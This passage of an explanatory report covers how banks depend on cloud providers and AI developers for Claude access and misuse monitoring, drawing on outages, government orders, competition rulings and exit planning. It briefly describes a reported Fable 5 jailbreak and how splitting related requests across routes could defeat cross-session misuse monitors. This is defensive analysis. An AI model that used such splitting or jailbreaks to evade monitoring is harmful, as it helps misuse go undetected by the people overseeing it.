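Market shares show how many other organisations could be affected by the same failure. The most recent worldwide figures, from the market research firm Synergy Research Group, gave AWS 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% for the third quarter of 2026, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Synergy measures revenue from rented computing infrastructure, platforms for building software, and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. It put the whole market at $167.7 billion for the quarter, about a third of it from AI-specific services.

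The providers' market shares depend on how the market is defined. The research firm Omdia gave AWS 32% of the market in the third quarter of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Global cloud infrastructure spending hits $102.6bn in Q3 2025*. Another firm, Synergy, put AWS at about 29% in the same quarter, as calculated from the yearly changes in ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre*. Leaving out private clouds raises the shares of the largest companies. In early 2026 the top three had 63% of Synergy's full market but 67% of public cloud services, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026).

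Regional figures can be much higher. The UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) covers the UK and the European Economic Area. It reports infrastructure and platforms separately and gives ranges to protect commercial secrets.

| Market and period | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, third quarter of 2026 (Synergy) | 26% | 19% | 16% |
| World, third quarter of 2025 (Synergy, worked back) | 29% | 20% | 13% |
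| World, third quarter of 2025 (Omdia) | 32% | 22% | 11% |
| UK and EEA infrastructure, 2024 (CMA) | 30–40% | 30–40% | 5–10% |
| UK and EEA platforms, 2024 (CMA) | 10–20% | 20–30% | 5–10% |

Synergy also counts Anthropic and OpenAI as cloud providers, with about 2% and 1% of the market. Both rent much of their computing power from the three large clouds, so the three clouds' market shares probably understate how much activity depends on them.

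None of these figures measures how many banks keep their AI monitoring with the same cloud provider, which is what a supervisor would most want to know. When the EFS beta opened, every EFS log was stored with either Amazon or Google, even though together they have only 42% of the market Synergy tracks.

### What competition authorities found

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. The staff, who had used the agency's power to demand internal documents, found that the cloud providers had obtained shares in the developers, rights to part of their revenue, and varying rights to consultation or exclusive terms. The developers had also agreed to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud services.

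The FTC staff were concerned that the partnerships could make it harder for other companies to obtain computing power and skilled engineers, make it more expensive for developers to switch clouds, and give the cloud providers sensitive technical and business information that their rivals lacked. The report was a market study, and the FTC did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. Anthropic's prospectus has since supported the last two concerns by describing how costly a move would be and warning that the cloud providers can see its prices and commercial terms.

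The UK's Competition and Markets Authority concluded in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. It found that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. Large customers were more likely to use several clouds, but most still spent the bulk of their money with one. Microsoft and AWS had earned returns well above their cost of capital for years, and Microsoft's licensing terms made its software more expensive or less useful on rival clouds.

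The CMA blamed low switching partly on egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their networks. These fees would hardly matter for the bank's EFS log, since moving the 1,200 GB in the earlier cost example would cost about $108. The technical barriers the CMA found, such as features that differ between clouds and staff skills that do not transfer, would matter much more. The bank could copy its log to Google Cloud in a day but would have to rebuild its permissions, keys, alerts and audit tools there.

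In the UK, the CMA's inquiry group recommended that the authority consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose specific rules on each company. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board declined to open strategic market status investigations for the time being, according to Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* said the authority would instead press the two companies on egress fees and on making their services work with others, and review progress after six months.

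By 16 October the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had concluded that the cloud providers could do more, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). The CMA also proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software. On 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence about identity and access management, among other tools. That request could eventually help a bank that wants to leave AWS, because permissions are among the hardest things to move.

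The European Commission went further in June 2026, when it reached the preliminary view that AWS and Azure were "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, although neither met the law's numerical thresholds. In a Reuters report carried by CNA on 30 November (*Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*), two unnamed sources said a final decision was due within weeks. Amazon and Microsoft would then have six months to comply. The law places extra duties on large technology companies, which already include letting customers move their data and making services work with those of rivals.

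The CMA and the European Commission disagree about the importance of AI. In 2025 the CMA found that AI played a limited role in customers' choice of cloud, though it expected that role to grow. According to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*, the Commission now considers AI tools and partnerships a "decisive factor". The market may have changed between the two findings. Google's cloud revenue doubled in the year to September 2026, with strong demand for its AI services.

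The Commission's proposed rules cover AWS and Azure but leave out Google Cloud despite its growth, and Microsoft has complained about the omission. Google is Anthropic's largest investor among the three clouds and has its largest minimum computing contract. It also sells Claude and runs EFS monitoring for some customers. A rule based on general cloud revenue could therefore miss a company that performs many of the functions a bank counts when measuring its dependence.

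### March 2026: the clouds kept selling Claude

Early in 2026, the three cloud providers had to decide whether to keep doing business with Anthropic after its dispute with the US Defense Department. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for suppliers tied to foreign adversaries. He also said that no company doing business with the US military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

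Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the US military. If the government had enforced Hegseth's statement in full, they would have had to choose between their defence contracts and Anthropic. But Anthropic said that the formal designation, which followed in early March, covered only the use of Claude in work for the department.

Microsoft was the first to say it would keep offering Claude to customers outside defence. Google and AWS followed that Friday, as Republic World's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft Back Anthropic AI for Civilian Use Despite Pentagon Ban* reported. Google said the designation did not prevent civilian use, and AWS excluded any work involving the Defense Department. A bank could therefore keep using Claude as before, except for any work it did on military payments.

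The cloud providers had considerable power in those few days. Their decision limited the damage to a single type of work, but they could have read the designation cautiously and stopped selling Claude to everyone. Bedrock customers would then have lost the model at once. Claude Platform customers might have kept it, but only while Anthropic could still rent enough computers.

Their decision also served their commercial interests, because they earned fees from selling Claude and had invested in its developer. They might not take the same legal risk for a small developer they had not invested in. The case shows that cloud providers can protect customers' access during a political dispute, but a bank has no guarantee that they will.

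### June 2026: one order withdrew two models worldwide

On 12 June, three days after the 30-day storage rule took effect for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a government letter at 5.21 pm Eastern time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter used export-control law to bar all foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

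Although the order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, the company concluded that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply, presumably because it could not reliably tell users' nationalities. Its other models stayed available.

Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5, essentially by asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find them. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check which side was right about the danger.

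Amazon may have had a part in what happened. In a Reuters report published by the news site TechCentral, one unnamed person said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was among several technology leaders who had raised security concerns about Anthropic's most advanced models with senior officials that week. Amazon did not confirm this. A spokesman said that governments often ask the company for advice about security risks and that it does not share details of those discussions.

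A single anonymous source is weak evidence, and even if the source was right, Jassy may not have asked for the order or caused it. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models, so it also stood to lose money, which makes a simple commercial motive less likely. But the report suggests another way a cloud provider could affect customers' access. It might see a security problem before others do, and officials would take its warning seriously.

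The case also shows a weakness in the seven-part count. On Bedrock, the bank would have recorded AWS as the supplier of every function, but Anthropic withdrew the models from all users because of a letter it received. Keeping the log and keys in the bank's own account made no difference, and moving to Claude Platform or another cloud would not have helped. The bank therefore needs to identify every company that can stop the service on its own, and any government that can give orders to one of those companies.

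In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. With such controls, Anthropic might have been able to keep serving some American users. But a bank with staff in London and Singapore would still have lost access to the models there, and it might have good legal reasons not to share employees' nationalities with a supplier.

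Fable 5 was back on sale by the time Anthropic announced EFS on 1 September, but customers had received no warning of the withdrawal and could not have known how long it would last.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

Technical failures can also cut customers off without anyone deciding to. On 20 October 2025, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted services around the world for about 15 hours. AWS traced the fault to DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use.

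Automated programs maintain the directory entry that tells other computers where to find the DynamoDB database. One program ran late and replaced a new version of the entry with an old one. Another then deleted the old version because it was out of date, which left DynamoDB with no address. Software that needed DynamoDB could no longer find it, although the database was still there.

AWS restored the address in less than three hours, but other systems took much longer to recover. The system that starts new virtual servers no longer had an accurate record of the machines it could use, so many customers could not add computing capacity until the afternoon. Some people could not sign in to AWS during the first hour and a half. A separate fault shut some customers out of the support centre, so they could not report the problem there.

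The effects also spread beyond Virginia. Some users of Redshift, an AWS data-analysis service, had trouble running queries in other regions because the service relied on an identity system in Virginia. Snapchat, Signal, the AI search company Perplexity, Lloyds Bank and the British tax authority all had outages.

If the bank in the example had run everything in that region, it could have lost access to Claude, the ability to sign in and its misuse alerts at the same time. Claude Platform might have kept working if Anthropic's machines for those requests were elsewhere and the service did not need the bank's bucket. In that case, the difference between three functions and seven would have mattered a great deal, though it might have been irrelevant if Anthropic's machines had been in the same AWS region.

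### The theft of Microsoft's signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers whom Microsoft linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. Their targets included the US commerce secretary, and they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, published its investigation in 2024.

The hackers had obtained a secret key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, which show a service who a user is. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and should have retired it long before. A software flaw also let tokens signed with the consumer key open business and government accounts. The hackers could therefore create tokens for users without stealing their passwords. The Board called the intrusion preventable. Microsoft could not establish how the hackers had got the key.

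The State Department discovered the theft because it paid for more detailed audit records and had written its own alert for unusual access to mailboxes. Many other Microsoft customers did not have those records, because they cost extra at the time. Microsoft later made more of them free.

A customer-managed encryption key might not stop a similar attack on an AI log, because the storage service would decrypt the files for a hacker who forged the identity of an employee allowed to read them. EFS's protected format might still keep the log unreadable, but would not protect the company's readable copies.

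In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, that could have let an attacker impersonate an administrator in almost any customer's organisation. Requesting the tokens needed to do this left no trace in the victim's logs. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and said it had found no evidence that anyone had used it. Even so, if a bank relies on one company for both identity and audit records, a single flaw could remove the protection of both.

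### The case for relying on a few large clouds

Large cloud providers can afford security teams that most of their customers cannot. Stephen Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, told Observer that the company uses AI to detect and respond to threats across its systems much faster than people could alone. AWS can also give each AI agent its own identity, limit what the agent can access and record its actions. A small company that built all this itself would probably do it worse and have no staff on duty to fix failures at night.

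The two failures only partly weaken this argument. AWS's engineers fixed the original fault within three hours, and few companies could have repaired a system of that size faster. Microsoft kept an old key in use despite having a large and capable security team, and a customer noticed the theft before Microsoft did. A cloud provider's expertise may make failures less frequent, but each one affects many customers at once.

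Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that when one provider supplies much of the infrastructure, the agents' software and the security controls, customers "still need ways to test whether those controls work as intended". The State Department's homemade alert was such a test. It worked because the department had access to detailed records and had decided for itself what to look for.

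Concentration could also make safeguards more uniform, though the companies have not yet achieved this. If Anthropic improves its monitoring software, only two cloud providers need to install the update to protect every EFS customer on a cloud-operated route. With fifty small providers, some would install it late, and attackers would look for those. For now, the same model comes with different rules on storage and human review on different clouds. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that customer verification also varies by access channel, which could limit its ability to keep out malicious users.

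The June order shows both the benefit and the drawback of having only a few control points. If Fable 5 had been dangerous, the government could have stopped its use worldwide with one letter, where it might otherwise have had to pursue dozens of suppliers. But the shutdown also took the model away from every bank and hospital that was using it properly, on evidence that none of them could examine. In March, by contrast, three large companies with their own lawyers and interests read a government statement narrowly, and their customers kept Claude. Smaller suppliers might have been more easily frightened into dropping it.

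## Reducing dependence and planning an exit

A bank can decide in advance how much of its work a cloud outage or government order would stop, though it cannot prevent either. It has five main ways to prepare, listed here roughly in order of cost.

### Five ways to prepare

The cheapest step is to keep readable copies of prompts, responses and alerts outside the main cloud account. According to Anthropic's *API safeguards tools*, Bedrock customers should store prompts and responses in a private S3 bucket for their own evaluation. On Claude Platform, the bank's application has to save the text because Anthropic does not supply prompts or responses through the Compliance API there. If the bank lost its AWS account, it would lose the S3 bucket too, so it also needs a copy elsewhere. At the prices assumed earlier, sending 1,200 GB to another cloud and storing it for a month would cost about $136.

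With these copies, the bank can finish an investigation after losing its account and test a replacement model on real work. The copies do not keep any service running, and they give thieves another archive to attack.

The bank can also hold its encryption keys outside the main cloud. AWS and Google Cloud both let customers encrypt stored files with a key from an outside system, such as a device in the bank's own data centre. If a hacker takes over the cloud account or a court orders the provider to hand over files, the bank can refuse to unlock them. After an exit, the bank can destroy the key to make any forgotten copies unreadable. An outside key does not protect text that the monitoring software has already decrypted, and it adds another system that can fail. The bank should ask whether EFS or PSP works with such a key.

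A second route to the same model is more expensive, mainly because of the staff time it takes. A bank that uses Claude on Bedrock could prepare Claude on Google Cloud as a backup. This would help if AWS had an outage, ran short of computing capacity or suspended the bank's account, but not if Anthropic withdrew the model. The bank has to set up the second route in advance because Anthropic's retention settings differ between routes. It also needs a storage bucket, permissions and approval for another company to process client documents, and it could not arrange these during an outage.

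Preparing a second model takes more work because the bank has to adapt its prompts and test the model on the bank's own tasks. The easiest choice is an older Claude model, which would have kept the bank working during the June withdrawal. But the 30-day rule does not cover older models, and the bank might have no cross-session monitoring while it used one.

A model from another developer also protects the bank if Anthropic itself fails, though both developers may rent computers from the same cloud provider. The bank can also avoid relying on that provider by running an open-weight model on its own machines. It would then have to supply its own safeguards, since neither EFS nor PSP would come with the model.

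The last option is to keep a way of working without any AI model. Suppose the bank's tool summarises 400 loan agreements a day and an employee would need 45 minutes for each. Replacing the tool would take 300 hours a day, or about 40 people. The bank is unlikely to keep 40 people in reserve, but if only 30 of the agreements are urgent, three people can handle them. Those three would need regular practice and access to the original documents. This option works whatever has happened to the suppliers, but the other 370 agreements have to wait.

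### What a second route is worth

Suppose each of two routes is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If they fail independently, the chance that both are down is 0.1% of 0.1%, or one in a million, so the bank would be without both for about 2.6 seconds a month.

Now suppose that 10% of each route's downtime comes from a cause that affects both. That shared part is 0.01% of the month, or 259 seconds. The remaining downtime, 0.09% of the month on each route, overlaps by chance for another 2 seconds. The total is about 4.4 minutes, roughly a hundred times the first figure. A third route with the same weakness would remove at most the 2 seconds of chance overlap.

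Several causes could affect both routes:

- **Identity service.** Customers sign in to both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS through AWS. Even routes on different clouds may rely on the same staff login system.
- **Model version.** If a new version of Claude misreads the bank's documents, it will do so on every route. The bank can keep one route on the old version for a week or two after an update, if the operator allows it.
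- **Withdrawal by the developer.** Anthropic could withdraw a model from every route after discovering a serious flaw.
- **Government order.** An order can stop one model everywhere, as in June, and a broader one could cover several developers.

The calculation also leaves out the time the bank needs to switch. If an engineer takes ten minutes to switch by hand, the bank loses those ten minutes in every outage that lasts ten minutes or more. A second route is hard to justify for an internal tool whose users can wait an hour, but it makes more sense for a fraud team that checks payments as they happen.

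Average downtime is a poor guide to rare, long failures. Microsoft had a 24-hour outage in November 2026, according to Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. A service that is down 0.1% of the time would take about 2.7 years to accumulate 24 hours of downtime.

Withdrawals can last much longer than outages. If the bank expected to lose a model for 30 days once every ten years, it would lose an average of six hours a month, compared with 43 minutes from ordinary outages. The ten-year figure is only an assumption, but under it a second model would prevent far more disruption than a second route. A bank that can afford only one should probably prepare the second model.

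Anthropic has not said publicly whether Claude stops when EFS cannot write to the log. If it does, an outside key system that fails 0.1% of the time could add 43 minutes of downtime a month, which would cancel out the benefit of the second route.

### What makes moving hard

Different developers' alerts are not directly comparable. A bank security team that phones a manager for every high-severity PSP alert may find that a Safety Case has no severity field. Developers may also set different thresholds for their categories. If alerts rise from ten a month to thirty after the bank changes developers, the cause could be more misuse or just a more sensitive detector.

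Collecting both kinds of alert in one system would not make them comparable. Anthropic and OpenAI have not announced a common format for these alerts or the logs behind them.

Some general formats could help. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework gives security events from different products the same field names, and OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of tools for recording what software does, has conventions for logging calls to AI models. But two developers using the same format could still disagree on what counts as an attempt to build a cyber weapon. The bank can define its own short record format, with fields for the time, model, route, category, severity, location of the readable transcript and the reviewer's decision. It would then convert each developer's alerts to that format and keep the originals.

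The detectors are a bigger problem because they belong to the developers. When a bank stops using Claude, it loses Anthropic's monitoring software too. It can write its own simple checks for its readable copies, such as an alert when a key's traffic suddenly rises to ten times its usual level or comes from an unfamiliar network address. These checks would work with any model and might catch many stolen keys, but they would be much less likely to recognise biological research that someone had divided into harmless-looking questions.

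The bank also loses its monitoring history, because another developer's software presumably cannot read the EFS log's protected format. If an attacker sent ten related requests over 20 days and the bank moved halfway through, the old and new monitors would each record only five of them. Even a move between two Claude routes might have this effect, because Anthropic has not publicly explained whether customers can copy an old log into a new bucket and have the software scan it.

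Access rules take time to rewrite. An AWS policy does not work on Google Cloud, and a mistake in rewriting it could let the wrong people read confidential prompts or stop the monitoring software from reading them. Before moving, the bank should write its rules in plain language, such as "only these four people may open a flagged transcript". It can then test each rule on the new cloud by having someone without permission try to break it.

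Transfer fees are a minor obstacle by comparison. Moving ten years of logs at the volume in the earlier cost example would cost around $13,000, probably less than the bank would spend rewriting and testing its permissions.

### What financial supervisors require

Banks have to plan for supplier failures whether or not they use AI. Outside suppliers caused a third of the technology failures covered by the first annual report under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), according to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026).

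Since January 2025, DORA has required financial companies to manage the risks from all their technology suppliers, including AI developers. It also allows the European financial supervisors to oversee the most important suppliers directly. In 2025 they named 19 of these, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. No company that only develops AI is on the list, but Reuters reported on 2 December 2026 that Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, expects AI companies to meet the criteria in future. He gave no timetable.

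The criteria include how much the financial sector relies on a supplier and how easily customers could replace it, according to PwC Legal. MFSA's *The European Supervisory Authorities Designate Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) describes how the supervisors chose the 19, starting with registers in which financial companies list their technology contracts. This method could understate dependence on Anthropic. A bank that uses Claude through Bedrock has its contract with AWS, so a supervisor who counted only direct contracts would miss the bank's dependence on Anthropic. Supervisors could correct for this by asking banks which models they use on each cloud.

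The UK Treasury designated Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle companies as "critical third parties" from 13 July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). None of the nine is primarily an AI developer. The designated companies must test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience* (2026).

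UK oversight covers only the specific services that the financial system depends on, so a bank cannot assume that supervisors have examined Bedrock, or the EFS monitoring that AWS runs there, just because AWS is on the list. In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended designating the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The Treasury has now designated the cloud providers. After the July announcement, the committee repeated that specific AI companies might also need designation as banks use AI more, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026).

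The United States has no equivalent public list. In June 2023 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued joint guidance on banks' relationships with suppliers. It covers all suppliers, but the regulators expect banks to take more care with those that support critical activities. Regulators can also examine certain services that outside companies perform for banks.

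| Regime | AI developers under direct oversight | Exit plan |
|---|---|---|
| EU: DORA | No company that only develops AI | For services that support critical or important functions, the financial company needs a documented and tested plan, alternative arrangements and a way to move its data. The contract must provide a transition period. |
| UK: supplier rules and the critical third parties regime | None among the nine, apart from Google and Microsoft as cloud providers | For material outsourcing, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects banks to plan for both an orderly exit and a sudden one. Designated suppliers must prepare for the orderly end of their critical services. |
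| US: 2023 joint guidance | No equivalent list | Banks should consider how they would move to another supplier, bring the work in-house or stop it. The guidance is not legally binding. |

The bank keeps its own duties in both the EU and the UK even when regulators oversee a supplier directly. How much planning it must do depends largely on what it uses Claude for. A tool that summarises loan agreements may not support a critical function, whereas one that decides which payments to block probably does. The bank should record why it classified a tool as critical or not, because a tool can become critical as more departments use it.

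European banks have a similar duty for suppliers outside technology. Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* (2026) explains that guidelines the European Banking Authority published in September still require an exit strategy where a supplier supports a critical or important function. The guidelines could cover, for example, a law firm that regularly reviews a bank's misuse alerts.

The exit rules in all three places predate EFS and PSP and deal mainly with business services and data. A bank could move its payment tool to another model within an hour, but the tool might then run without cross-session monitoring for weeks. A supervisor should therefore ask how long the monitoring gap would last and who would accept the risk.

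### The costs of spreading suppliers

A second supplier brings its own keys, permissions, audit records and software updates, and each gives an attacker another opportunity. Madelein van der Hout of Forrester told Observer that large companies will need to govern agents on different clouds and models as one environment. She said she did not think the industry had fully solved this.

Spreading traffic can also weaken detection. Suppose an attacker sends ten related requests, and the monitoring software raises an alert if it finds at least eight of them in one log. If all ten take a single route, the software catches the attack. If the bank's system divides them at random between two routes with separate logs, the chance that either log contains eight or more is about 11%.

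Sending both routes' records to one bucket might restore a complete record, if EFS allows it, but a fault in that bucket could then stop both routes. A better compromise for most banks is to use one main route and send about 2% of ordinary traffic to the backup. In the same example, the main log would contain at least eight of the requests about 99.9% of the time, and the bank would still know that the backup works. An attacker with keys to both routes could deliberately split the requests between them, so the bank should store the backup's keys separately and limit how much traffic can be sent with them.

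Wraight reports that Form3, a payments company, runs its services across several cloud providers at once. A company whose customers expect payments to go through at any hour can justify the expense of running several clouds at full capacity more easily than a bank with a document tool can.

The bank would need staff who understand both alert formats, can work in both consoles and can cover nights and holidays. It would not need twice as many people to review alerts, because the total traffic stays the same. It would also have to repeat its security tests and supplier reviews. If only one engineer understands the backup, the bank will depend on that engineer instead of on a supplier.

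### An exit rehearsal

This rehearsal is for a bank that runs its loan tool on Claude through Bedrock with EFS. Its second route is Claude on Google Cloud, and its second model is an OpenAI model with PSP. The times are suggestions, and the bank should shorten them for services that cannot wait.

**Trigger.** At 9 am, the organiser blocks the tool's access to Bedrock. At 11 am, the organiser announces that Anthropic has withdrawn the model from every route. At 2 pm, the second model becomes unavailable too.

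The head of lending decides when to switch, and a named deputy takes over if they do not answer within five minutes. The head of security decides how long the tool may run without cross-session monitoring.

| Step | Time allowed | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The duty engineer confirms the fault and calls the head of lending. | 15 minutes | The alarm and the call both have a recorded time. |
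| 2. The head of lending decides whether to switch and which documents may go to Google Cloud. | 15 minutes | The decision is in writing and matches the bank's client contracts. |
| 3. The security team checks that the outside archive contains every open alert and its transcripts. | 30 minutes | A reviewer opens a case without signing in to AWS. |
| 4. Engineers move the tool to Claude on Google Cloud. | 30 minutes | The tool summarises 20 test agreements, and new records reach the Google bucket. |
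| 5. The security team sends a test event that it has agreed with Anthropic. | One working day | The alert reaches the person on duty. |
| 6. After the 11 am announcement, engineers switch to the OpenAI model. | Two hours | Reviewers compare 50 summaries with earlier ones and find no increase in serious errors. |
| 7. After 2 pm, staff take over the urgent agreements. | One hour to start | Staff finish all the agreements due that day and list the ones that can wait. |
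| 8. The bank practises a permanent exit on a test account by moving its records and revoking the old supplier's access. | 30 days | The old software's attempts to read the bucket fail, and preserved evidence still opens. |

The third step checks the archive because the bank may not be able to copy anything out of AWS during a real outage. The fifth step allows a full day because Anthropic has not said how often EFS scans the log. If no alert arrives by then, the head of security has to decide whether the tool can stay on the new route.

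The bank should repeat the rehearsal at least once a year and after any major change to the model, the monitoring or the login system. The people who wrote the plan should watch without helping, since they may be away when the bank needs to use the plan.
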